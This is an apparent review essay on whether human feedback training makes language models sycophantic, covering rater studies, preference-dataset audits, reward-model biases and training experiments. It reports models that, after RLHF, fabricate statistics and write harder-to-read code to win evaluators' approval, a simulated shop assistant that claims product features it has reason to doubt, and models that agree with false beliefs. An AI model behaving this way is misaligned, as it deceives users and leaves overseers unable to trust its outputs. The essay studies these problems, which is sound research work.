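Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes prefer a convincing sycophantic answer to a truthful correction. The largest experiments on how people rate agreement concern personal advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves as a person in a conflict taken from a Reddit forum, whose members had judged that person to be in the wrong. Participants weren't told the verdict, and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or sided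 with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

Participants rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the source more and were 13% more inclined to return to it. Among those who discussed a real conflict, approval made them about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and about 10% less willing to make amends.

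One of the imagined-conflict experiments varied tone separately from agreement. Half of the replies were warm and human-like, and half were neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on the quality ratings, but agreement did. Comparisons in which the agreeing answers may also be more encouraging provide weaker evidence that agreement itself affects ratings.

Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral reply, however. They had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Every reply that withheld approval expressed disapproval, so the difference in ratings could reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a taste for flattery. The participants were also judging replies about their own conduct, real or imagined, whereas a paid rater usually judges an answer to a stranger. The standard of correctness was a Reddit community's verdict, which is a social norm rather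 than a fact like the cause of arthritis.

These participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Many seem not to have recognised that the chatbot was simply taking their side, so it would be wrong to conclude that they knowingly chose flattery over the truth.

A model can also lose people's trust by agreeing with them. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), some participants used a GPT model for the first part of a task that agreed with whatever they said, even when they were wrong. A control group chose to follow the language model's outputs 94% of the time, significantly more often than the group that had used the agreeing model. These results may differ from Cheng and colleagues' because people can more easily notice a model endorsing a factual mistake than taking their side too readily in a quarrel. The experiments also measured different things,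 and a user can enjoy an answer without acting on it.

### When raters do not notice that their choice has changed

All these studies treat a vote or a score as a record of what the rater thought. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how well raters know their own choices by secretly swapping them, a method called choice blindness. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. For four of the pairs, participants then saw the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and were asked to justify it. They objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed.

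One pair concerned why Lucifer is called the "morning star". A participant chose an answer that explained the connection with the planet Venus. The next page showed an answer that called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

Other participants adopted the swapped answer less completely. Wu used language models to classify the justifications, with some manual checking. Forty-two drew on the swapped answer, 69 described the answer the participant had actually chosen, and 71 were too vague to trace to either. The swaps were also hard to spot because the page showed a single answer with no A or B label, while professional rating tools often keep both answers in view.

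The experiment provides little evidence about whether raters choose true answers, because Wu did not record which answers were accurate. The swaps also happened after the vote, and an ordinary rating tool would have stored the original choice, so the 91% does not measure how often votes were false or arbitrary. The results suggest that a written justification is weak evidence of why someone voted as they did, even when it mentions accuracy. They are consistent with hasty reading, which would also let factual errors through, but a rater who had carefully checked one fact might still fail to recognise the answer's wording a moment later.

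Wu also tested 15 language models as AI judges. After a model had chosen an answer and explained its choice, the experimenter calmly attributed the opposite choice to it. Nine models accepted the false attribution in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4 to 33%. Many could apparently rely on their earlier explanation. When the models had given only a letter, acceptance rose significantly in four of them, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

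Open pressure changed models' choices far more often. When the experimenter stated the model's choice correctly but called the other answer much better and urged it to reconsider, the typical model switched in 91% of trials. Developers who collect a single verdict from an AI judge would not normally argue with it. But if a judge's verdict can change this easily, an opinion in its instructions could plausibly influence it too.

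### What random errors do to a reward model

Wu then examined how much damage faulty votes would cause by swapping the preferred and rejected labels on a random share of the pairs in HH-RLHF. The experiment used two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. It took about 16% wrong labels to halve the average margin between the scores of preferred and rejected answers in the smaller model, and about 33% in the larger one. Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score, was a poor indicator of this damage. In the smaller model it fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%, and it dropped to chance only at 50%.

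The Bradley-Terry formula explains the difference. Suppose raters prefer one answer 60 to 40, and then a random fifth of the votes flip. The split becomes 56 to 44, because 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. The fitted score difference shrinks from 0.405 to 0.241, but the same answer still scores higher. A measure based only on which answer scores higher does not change in this case, although training against the reward would favour that answer less strongly.

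The weaker signal also affected answer selection. In a best-of-N test with up to 64 answers per prompt, a reward model trained with half the labels swapped did no better than random selection, though its scores for the selected answers still rose with N. Wu measured success with a reward model trained on the original labels, so the test shows a loss of agreement with the HH-RLHF raters, whether or not those raters had chosen the accurate answers.

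The damage from wrong labels depends on which pairs are mislabeled as well as how many. Wu swapped 30% of the labels in two other ways, first on the pairs with the widest score margins and then on those with the narrowest. Errors on the widest-margin pairs did limited damage, but the same number on the narrowest-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal. If comparisons between an accurate answer and a pleasing one are often close, mislabeling them could be especially harmful.

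Unlike a bias towards agreement, raters' random errors shrink every preference towards an even split, whether it favours accuracy or flattery. Errors from a shared misconception all point in the same direction, so more votes would not average them out.

### Separating ignorance, haste and preference

In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on problems with a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one, and 12 of 24 reported no difference between them. When one participant had a mistaken theory about a machine-learning task, the less sycophantic chatbot pointed to overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its training data. The participant remained convinced that overfitting wasn't the problem and rated the chatbot as unreliable. Asking this person to rate more carefully would probably have made little difference. Models may also make errors harder to detect, since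 Wu cites work by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF itself taught models to mislead people.

Hosking and colleagues told the crowdworkers in their study to look up facts on Google or Wikipedia. The workers earned £0.60 for each pair of outputs, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two outputs for seven kinds of error, which left little time to look things up. The researchers, who worked more carefully, found several times as many factual errors.

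This comparison is suggestive, but the researchers differed from the crowdworkers in knowledge and motivation as well as care. We can't tell from it whether the crowdworkers failed to check for errors or would have missed them anyway. Hosking and colleagues recommend trained raters with an incentive to be accurate, which would address both possibilities but wouldn't show which one explains the missed errors.

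Evidence that people recognise the better answer and still choose the pleasing one is harder to find. The closest comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), in which 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI and then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was picked 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging AI more often said that it gave the most objective advice. Many participants seem to have chosen a conversation partner for reasons other than the quality of its advice. The experimenters did not establish whether participants thought the sycophantic AI was wrong about anything.

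A single experiment could estimate how common each cause is. Researchers would show the knuckle answers to three groups of raters. One group would get extra time and a search engine, another a reliable summary of the medical evidence, and the third no help. All the raters would say which answer is more accurate and, separately, which they prefer. If extra time and a search engine corrected the accuracy judgements, the main problem would be that raters don't check. If only the summary corrected them, the main problem would be that raters can't work out the answer for themselves. Raters who identified B as more accurate but still preferred A would be knowingly choosing the pleasing answer.

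## What preference datasets and reward models favour

Preference data record only which answer won, so auditors have to infer what raters rewarded from how winning and losing answers differ. Before 2023, several researchers suspected that human feedback teaches models to flatter. Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause in the data, and later papers often cite their audit for the claim that raters reward agreement.

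### Agreement in Anthropic's helpfulness data

The 15,000 pairs in their audit came from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 judged which answer in a pair had more of each of the 23 features, or whether the two were level. The researchers coded these judgements as +1, −1 or 0 and fitted the formula

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

where φ is the code for a feature and α is its estimated weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference in score split into 23 parts. It predicted 71.3% of the votes on pairs held back for testing, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

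When other features were equal, answers won more often if they better matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences, or if they were more truthful. Matching the user was consistently one of the strongest predictors of the votes, although an authoritative tone sometimes predicted them better. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%.

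The agreement feature is broad enough to include answers that respect a user's stated taste in food or confirm something true. The regression holds truthfulness constant, but only as GPT-4 judged it. It shows that raters rewarded agreement in general, but it does not show how much of that reward went to agreement with users who were wrong.

### Persuasive falsehoods against corrections

Sharma and colleagues assembled 266 misconceptions, which remove this ambiguity because the user is always wrong. They sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, using the probability that Claude 2, Anthropic's chat model at the time, assigned to each one being true. The claim about knuckles is in the third-easiest level.

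For each misconception, they prepared a sycophantic answer and two kinds of correction. To get the sycophantic answer, they told a model to deceive people subtly, sampled 4,096 answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. One correction was a bare sentence such as "That seems wrong to me", and the other was a paragraph explaining why the belief is false.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. This may partly reflect a preference for more substantial answers, since a bare correction gives no reasons. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually scored it above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

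Crowdworkers then compared the sycophantic answers with the explained corrections, casting five votes on each misconception. The instructions asked only which answer was better and told them not to look anything up. The crowdworkers tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Many probably could not tell which answer was true. A wish to hear their own views confirmed is unlikely to explain most of their mistakes, because none of them was the user who had stated the belief.

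These rates are closer to a worst case than to ordinary data. Sharma and colleagues selected each sycophantic answer from thousands for its high score, but they describe no such selection for the corrections. The hardest level also includes claims like "learning music helps boost your thinking", where the dispute is over how strong the evidence is, and they acknowledge that a few of the misconceptions may be true.

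They also tested whether the reward model would pick a truthful answer when one was available. For each misconception, they drew 4,096 answers from the model they had instructed to deceive, some of which were truthful anyway. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model's top choice was sycophantic about 75% of the time, whereas a perfect judge would have chosen a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time. The reward model chose truthful answers more often when the researchers began the conversation with a request for factual accuracy, so its ordinary scores did not fully reflect its ability to recognise the truth.

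### Sorting agreement by whether the user is right

In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta revisited the question with a method that accounts for the validity of the user's claim. They sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset in which raters from five countries choose among four answers. They kept only the 41,783 examples in which the user made a claim.

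A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, graded the answers. It first labelled each claim, for example as valid, invalid, contested or unsupported. It then rated each answer's agreeableness on a seven-point scale, from 0 for a strong challenge to the claim to 6 for an explicit endorsement. The researchers' main measure is a margin, the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

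| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

On HH-RLHF, this result is close to the earlier one. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time, compared with a maximum of about 56% in the regression, which held 22 other features constant. The corresponding figures are 59% in Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment.

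Interpretations of the preference for agreement differ. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the margin in favour of agreement was more than 14 points for valid factual claims, where agreeing is usually right. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, it was +23.4 in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter because they generally prefer agreement.

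However, comparing margins across types of claim can mislead because the share of ties also varies. The researchers report that, among Community Alignment's American raters, 80% of pairs on valid factual claims were ties and the margin was +3.4. On false factual claims, only 52% were ties and the margin was +10.1. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time when the user was right and 60% when the user was wrong. The sample is small, with 375 pairs on false claims, but these raters showed no sign of favouring agreement less when the user was wrong.

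The paper's counts of outright faults show the same pattern. The grader flagged an answer for inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correction, and for inappropriate pushback if it strongly challenged a valid one. Preferred answers were at most 2.3 percentage points more likely to agree inappropriately. This gap is small partly because in more than 80% of pairs, both answers had the fault or neither did, and such pairs cannot show which answer raters prefer. The next table covers only pairs in which exactly one answer had the fault.

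| Dataset | Inappropriate agreement won | Inappropriate pushback won |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 26% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 39% |

Raters who rewarded accuracy above all would have voted against both unwarranted challenges and unwarranted agreement. In all three datasets, raters voted against unwarranted challenges but not against unwarranted agreement. The vote against challenges was clearest in Chatbot Arena, where the voters were the users being challenged. The two audits are therefore compatible. Much of the reward for agreement in these datasets goes to answers that rightly agree, as the Meta researchers argue, but raters did little to penalise answers that wrongly agreed.

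### How far to trust the grader

A language model graded the hundreds of thousands of claims and answers behind these figures, so its errors affect them. Three of the researchers labelled 299 answers for inappropriate agreement, settling some of their differences by discussion. The grader matched their majority verdict on 92% of the answers. It found all 131 cases the majority had identified but also flagged 24 answers the majority had cleared. Some of the "inappropriate" agreement that won votes was therefore probably acceptable, and the raters may have done somewhat better than the second table suggests. The grader also matched expert labels on 93% of a further 99 examples.

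That validation covers the yes-or-no flag. The seven-point scale used to calculate the margin is less reliable, because the grader mostly confused neighbouring categories, such as implicit and explicit validation. When two other language models graded many of the same pairs, any two of the three graders agreed on which answer was more agreeable, or that neither was, in only 54 to 61% of cases. The margins were still positive in all three datasets with every grader. Random grading errors would make the margins look smaller than they are, but errors the graders share could distort them in either direction.

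### Why the datasets differ

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the datasets differ partly because of their annotation protocols. A Chatbot Arena voter picks the answer they personally like, while a Community Alignment rater may treat the choice as a question about values. The large Chatbot Arena margin on invalid moral claims also fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people reward sycophancy more when they rate answers to their own prompts.

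Other differences between the datasets could produce the same pattern. Chatbot Arena has the largest share of users who seemed defensive or wanted validation, and agreement generally did better with such users. For valid claims, the margin for agreement was +21.8 when the user seemed closed to criticism and +13.4 when the user seemed open to it. For invalid claims from users open to criticism, it was −3.5, so these voters slightly favoured being challenged. The two answers in Chatbot Arena also usually come from different models, and the more agreeable model may have been better in other ways. Community Alignment contains more conversations about users' views of themselves. Language does not seem to explain its small margin, since the margin was +0.7 among its English examples. Isolating the protocol's effect would require an experiment that gave raters the same pairs under each protocol.

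An answer can also agree with a user in several ways. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of social sycophancy, compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. In these data, raters seem to have rewarded a gentle manner but not acceptance of the user's premise.

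### Political and cultural values in reward models

Preference data can also reflect the norms of a group. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic in a similar style. Three public reward models trained on human preferences all gave the left-leaning statements a higher average score.

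To see whether the lean would appear without votes from raters who leaned left or favoured left-leaning answers for some other reason, the researchers trained new reward models to score correct answers above incorrect ones. They used four datasets, after removing the few examples with political content: claims based on Wikipedia, science questions, TruthfulQA and a set of obvious facts and falsehoods written by language models. They trained three sizes of base model on each dataset, and 11 of the 12 resulting reward models still scored left-leaning statements higher.

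A reward model can therefore lean left even when its training comparisons contain no rater's opinion, so a political lean is weak evidence that raters put their group's norms above the truth. The lean might come from quirks of wording, for instance if false statements and right-leaning ones both contain more negations. The researchers checked this with a simple model that uses only short sequences of words. It reproduced the lean for the facts written by language models, but showed no clear relationship to the results on the other three datasets.

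Another possibility is that the evidence supports one side on more of the disputed questions, so a reward model that had learnt to recognise truth would favour that side. The lean should then be strongest on topics that depend on established facts. The reward models trained on human preferences partly fit this prediction, since they leaned left most strongly on climate change, though almost as strongly on animal rights. Those trained on facts fit it less well, because they leaned left much more on labour unions than on climate change and favoured the right on taxation and the death penalty. The statements mix facts with values, so the experiment cannot show how much of the lean reflects accuracy. Testing the checkable statements separately would be fairer.

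A third explanation is that reward models inherit values from their base language models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary as a possible answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked words about individual success and ability higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about love and relationships lower. One developer had trained a Llama version and a Gemma version on the same preference data, and the top answers were variations of "Freedom" for the Llama version and "Love" for the Gemma version.

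This difference was already present in the base models' word probabilities. When Christian and colleagues trained their own pairs of reward models on identical data, the gap was widest at the beginning, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Training on roughly 100,000 comparisons or more considerably reduced the gap between Llama and Gemma, but did not close the gap between either of them and reward models built on Qwen, a third family of language models.

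This experiment is good evidence that a reward model can favour values its raters did not supply. It does not establish where the political lean came from, because Fulay and colleagues built all their fact-trained reward models on one model family, Pythia. They also cite earlier work in which base models leaned to the right before fine-tuning. If Pythia does too, simple inheritance from it would not explain the reward models' lean to the left.

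Which values a reward model appears to favour also depends on the test. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) gave seven reward models questions from American opinion surveys and converted their scores for the possible answers into percentages. Elle then compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups and found that the reward models were closest to people from the American South with less formal education. This is hard to reconcile with a general lean to the left, especially since UltraRM and a reward model from OpenAssistant appear in both studies. The methods may explain the difference, because a reward model that scores all the options about equally will resemble a group whose members are divided, even if it scores the left-leaning option slightly higher each time.

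*EVALUESTEER* (2025) is closer to the earlier finding. It reports that reward models favour secular values over traditional ones, prefer more liberal positions on abortion and homosexuality, and put less weight on authority and national pride. It also reports that an answer's style consistently influenced reward models more than the values it expressed.

Unlike most political and cultural values, stereotypes can lead a reward model to make factual errors. One test item in Elle's study describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing a bombing and adds that the Christian confessed. The Christian was therefore probably responsible, but a reward model that has learned the stereotype may still score "The Muslim" highest. UltraRM and Starling-RM were among the models that did well on items like this. Elle found stereotyped preferences in other reward models, but these preferences followed no common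 pattern.

### From the data to the trained model

An audit can show that answers agreeing with the user are preferred more often in a dataset, but this correlation does not determine what a model will learn from it. Sharma and colleagues saw opposite results with a single reward model, the one used to train Claude 2. On prompts in which the user attributes a famous poem to the wrong poet, best-of-N selection among an earlier model's answers made repeating the mistake less common. Repeating the mistake became more common during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, as did flattering feedback on users' arguments. The two procedures used different starting models and different prompts. Scores on a fixed set of answers could not have predicted both outcomes.

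Shapira and colleagues' theory helps explain why. In it, the effect of training depends on the highest-scoring answers and on how often the base policy already agrees with the user, and a dataset's average margin measures neither. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the votes they audited, so their margins do not estimate how much sycophancy training on those votes would cause.

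A model may also learn to flatter before it is trained on preference data. *Don't Blame The Preferences* follows three open models through their stages of training and measures sycophancy in three ways, which gives nine comparisons. After the stage in which the models learn to imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and left it unchanged or lower in the other five. One measure was how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. Preference training increased this in one model and reduced it in the other two.

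## Training experiments: what happens to truthfulness

The most direct way to find out what a model learns from a reward is to train it on that reward and compare its answers before and after. The comparison must measure separately how often the answers are correct and how much people approve of them. Both rose when OpenAI trained InstructGPT. In later experiments, approval rose while correctness stayed level or fell, and differences in how the experiments were set up help explain why.

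### InstructGPT's gains in 2022

OpenAI said that greater truthfulness was one of the main aims of its work on InstructGPT. To measure it, Ouyang and colleagues used tasks in which the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising a text. GPT-3 made up information in 41% of these answers and InstructGPT in 21%. The contractors who identified the made-up information could check the answers against the source text.

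The researchers also used TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions include "Can coughing effectively stop a heart attack?" Human raters judged the preference-trained models' answers both truthful and informative slightly more often than GPT-3's, and the difference was statistically significant. The smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, was an exception and did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

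Automatic scores from language models trained to judge TruthfulQA answers showed a much larger gain. According to the paper's acknowledgements, these scores overstated the gain, but they are still somewhat useful for telling the stages of training apart. The table gives the scores for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters.

| Model | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% |
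| After imitating contractors' answers | 51.5% | 27.1% |
| After preference training | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| After preference training mixed with text prediction (InstructGPT) | 71.2% | 68.9% |

OpenAI mixed in text prediction because preference training alone had lowered the model's scores on several standard language tests.

Training the model to imitate the contractors' example answers made many more of its answers true, but almost half of those true answers gave the questioner no information. After preference training, nearly every true answer was informative. If the automatic scores rank the stages correctly, the model learned something from the contractors' votes that it had not learned from their example answers. The fall in made-up information from 41% to 21% covers both stages, so it doesn't show how much the votes contributed.

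GPT-3 also left plenty of room for improvement. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it wrote that a pumpkin is a strong magnet, an answer contractors could reject without any expertise. TruthfulQA exaggerates GPT-3's weakness, since its creators picked some of the questions because GPT-3 failed them, but the gain on the other questions was only a couple of percentage points smaller. OpenAI had also screened the contractors and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Its instructions named truthfulness as a criterion, though helpfulness took priority during training.

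InstructGPT still did badly on questions with a false premise. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, its answer described several of the "many theories" before adding that no hard scientific evidence supported them. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training set contained few prompts with false premises. InstructGPT's gains therefore come mostly from questions on which accuracy and agreement with the user do not conflict.

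### Higher approval without more correct answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used tasks with known correct answers to compare what people approved of with what was right. In the question-answering task, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Several people working without a time limit had already established the right answer. In the programming task, a program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

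The researchers used two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs. After training both to imitate good examples, they ran reinforcement learning with three rewards. They trained two reward models for the questions, one on people's ratings of answers and arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, people had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

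Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the answers, with access to the passage and three minutes for each answer. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them. The evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after the reinforcement learning.

| Reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
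|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of answers and arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two easiest tests (programs) | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose under any of the three rewards. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so the change comes from how the model presented its errors. With the first reward, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

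The evaluators' comments show that before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more relevant. On a question about the effects of moving money to open-access journals, the trained model chose the wrong answer and supported it with fabricated figures about savings to the British and Australian economies. An evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

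The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled branching. Evaluators who could not follow the logic fell back on running tests. One evaluator was certain that a faulty program worked after it passed all four tests the evaluator had written, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests.

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort does not explain their mistakes. Depending on the reward, between 71% and 90% of them made more mistakes after the model was trained than before, which means the result was not due to a few gullible people.

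Wen and colleagues tested whether a probe of the model's internal activations could detect such errors. This kind of probe had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on their own programming model it did little better than chance. The model may not have represented its faulty programs as faulty, or the probe may have measured the wrong signal.

### How far the misleading-answers result extends

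Wen and colleagues tested small models on two kinds of task, and a more capable model might have found it easier to win approval by solving more of the problems. The time limits probably raised the evaluators' error rates. Few people can read a passage of about 5,000 tokens in three minutes, and evaluators used all of their time. But the limits applied to the final judgements, so they do not explain what the models learnt. The people whose ratings trained the first reward model had no time limit.

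The programming result involves human feedback only indirectly, since the reward came from two tests. The reward did resemble human judgement. It had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator and another and higher than the 0.49 between actual correctness and the verdicts. Even so, the experiment shows what happens when a developer rewards a shortcut that people use. Ratings from people who used a wider range of checks might have taught the model something else.

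The question-answering model may not have been given the passage. The paper's summary of its training data lists only the question and the answer options as the model's input, and it lists no passage for the reward model either. Elsewhere, however, the paper describes the trained model as picking out fragments of the text to support its case. If neither network had the passage, the question-answering model had little chance of learning to answer from the evidence, and the reward model could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones. That would be an extreme form of the partial view that Lang and colleagues analysed. A model that could read the passage, trained on ratings from people who had checked it, might have learnt to quote accurately.

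A further run addresses some of these doubts. The researchers kept the models and the training method but rewarded only correct answers, or programs that passed all the tests. Correctness rose, and the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose much less than it had under the other rewards. Approval rose only slightly or fell, partly because this reward did not encourage good explanations, and evaluators of the question-answering model often chose "not sure". So the errors had become more convincing because of the rewards based on approval, or on an imitation of it, rather than because of reinforcement learning itself.

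### A shop assistant that stops reporting the facts

A model that makes more false statements after training may no longer represent the facts accurately, or it may still represent them but no longer report them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Machine Bullshit*. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" to mean speech produced without regard to whether it is true.

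Their main experiment takes place in a simulated shop. A customer who can see only the prices asks an assistant for a product with a particular feature, such as an 8K screen. The assistant has a table of product details. The researchers varied one entry in the table so that the feature was present, absent or unknown for the cheapest of the three products. They used 1,200 scenarios of each kind and compared Llama models before and after RLHF that optimized for the user's immediate satisfaction. A language model then classified what the assistant claimed about the feature. These are the results for Llama 3 8B.

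| Table entry | Claimed the feature was present | Expressed uncertainty | Claimed it was absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Unknown | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

Training multiplied the odds of an unfounded positive claim by about 21 when the entry was blank and by about 16 when the table ruled the feature out. Averaged over the three conditions, the share of accurate reports fell from 71% to 44%.

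The assistant did become more accurate about products that had the feature the customer wanted. The same training would have raised overall accuracy on a test in which more than about 81% of the products had the feature and the rest were split evenly between products that lacked it and products for which this was unknown.

To estimate what the assistant took to be true, the researchers put a multiple-choice question to it about the feature and recorded the probability that it gave to a positive answer. They then calculated a Bullshit Index:

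index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between these probabilities and the assistant's yes-or-no claims to the customer. If the claims follow the probabilities closely, the index is near 0, even when the probabilities are mistaken. It is also near 0 for a consistent liar, whose claims are the reverse of what it takes to be true. If the claims have nothing to do with the probabilities, the index is near 1. It rose by 0.285 after RLHF.

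Training that scrambled the model's grasp of the facts would also raise the index, so this figure alone is not conclusive. Better evidence comes from the cases in which the assistant gave the feature a low probability. RLHF made positive claims much more common in those cases, as one would expect if the model recognized that the feature was probably absent but did not say so. After training, the assistant also claimed the feature less often when the table ruled it out than when the entry was blank, so the information still had some effect. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it.

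That conclusion depends on treating multiple-choice probabilities as a measure of belief. The assistant also had the facts in its prompt, which made them easy to retain. A model that answers from memory, as it would on the knuckle question, might respond differently to the same reward.

The paper's main text does not specify whether people or a language model gave the ratings used in training, so the experiment is better evidence about immediate satisfaction as a training goal than about how human raters vote. Training did increase satisfaction. More than 80% of answers received the top rating afterwards, a rise of 48% over the untrained model.

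Liang and colleagues estimated how much worse customers' purchases turned out when an answer contained a given kind of misleading language. The harm associated with paltering, the use of true statements to give a false impression, nearly doubled after RLHF, and paltering overtook unsupported claims as the most damaging kind.

A shop favours this behaviour because the assistant has information that customers lack, good news pleases them, and they give their rating before they can find out whether they were misled. The increases were much smaller in two tests outside the shop. Paltering rose by 57.8 percentage points in the shop, but by 7.9 points across 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of AI assistant and by 4.1 points on political topics. Unsupported claims, vague qualifiers and empty rhetoric rose by 4 to 10 points in those two tests.

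The smaller figures are also less certain. They come from an AI judge, and the categories are hard to apply. When people classified the same kind of material, they agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. The AI judge matched the majority's verdict 70 to 90% of the time. Some categories also have little to do with falsehood, since a vague qualifier such as "may help" can be accurate. The shop results on product features avoid most of these problems because the researchers knew what was in the table.

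### Warmth training without any ratings

Rewarding a warm tone could reduce accuracy even if no rater voted for a false statement. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested a related possibility without preference data in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026). They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts. They then trained five models, GPT-4o and four open models, to imitate the rewritten replies.

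The researchers tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The original models got 4% to 35% of questions wrong, depending on the model and the test. Warmth training raised error rates by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was largest on medical questions (8.6 points) and smallest on trivia (4.9 points). The abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for any of the four tests.

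The gap in error rates between the warm and original models widened to 11 percentage points when users stated a false belief. When users expressed sadness but no belief, it widened to 11.9 points. In the paper's example, a user who is feeling down suggests that the earth is flat. The original model corrects this, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

Several checks suggest that warmth caused the increase in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

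The researchers also retrained three of the models on the same conversations, rewritten in a cold, direct style. Changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, and the cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm ones. So retraining on these conversations does not by itself make a model less accurate. The warm and cold replies may still differ in more than warmth. For example, a validating phrase can be hard to separate from a hint of agreement. Instructing the original models to be warm, without retraining them, produced a weaker and less consistent effect.

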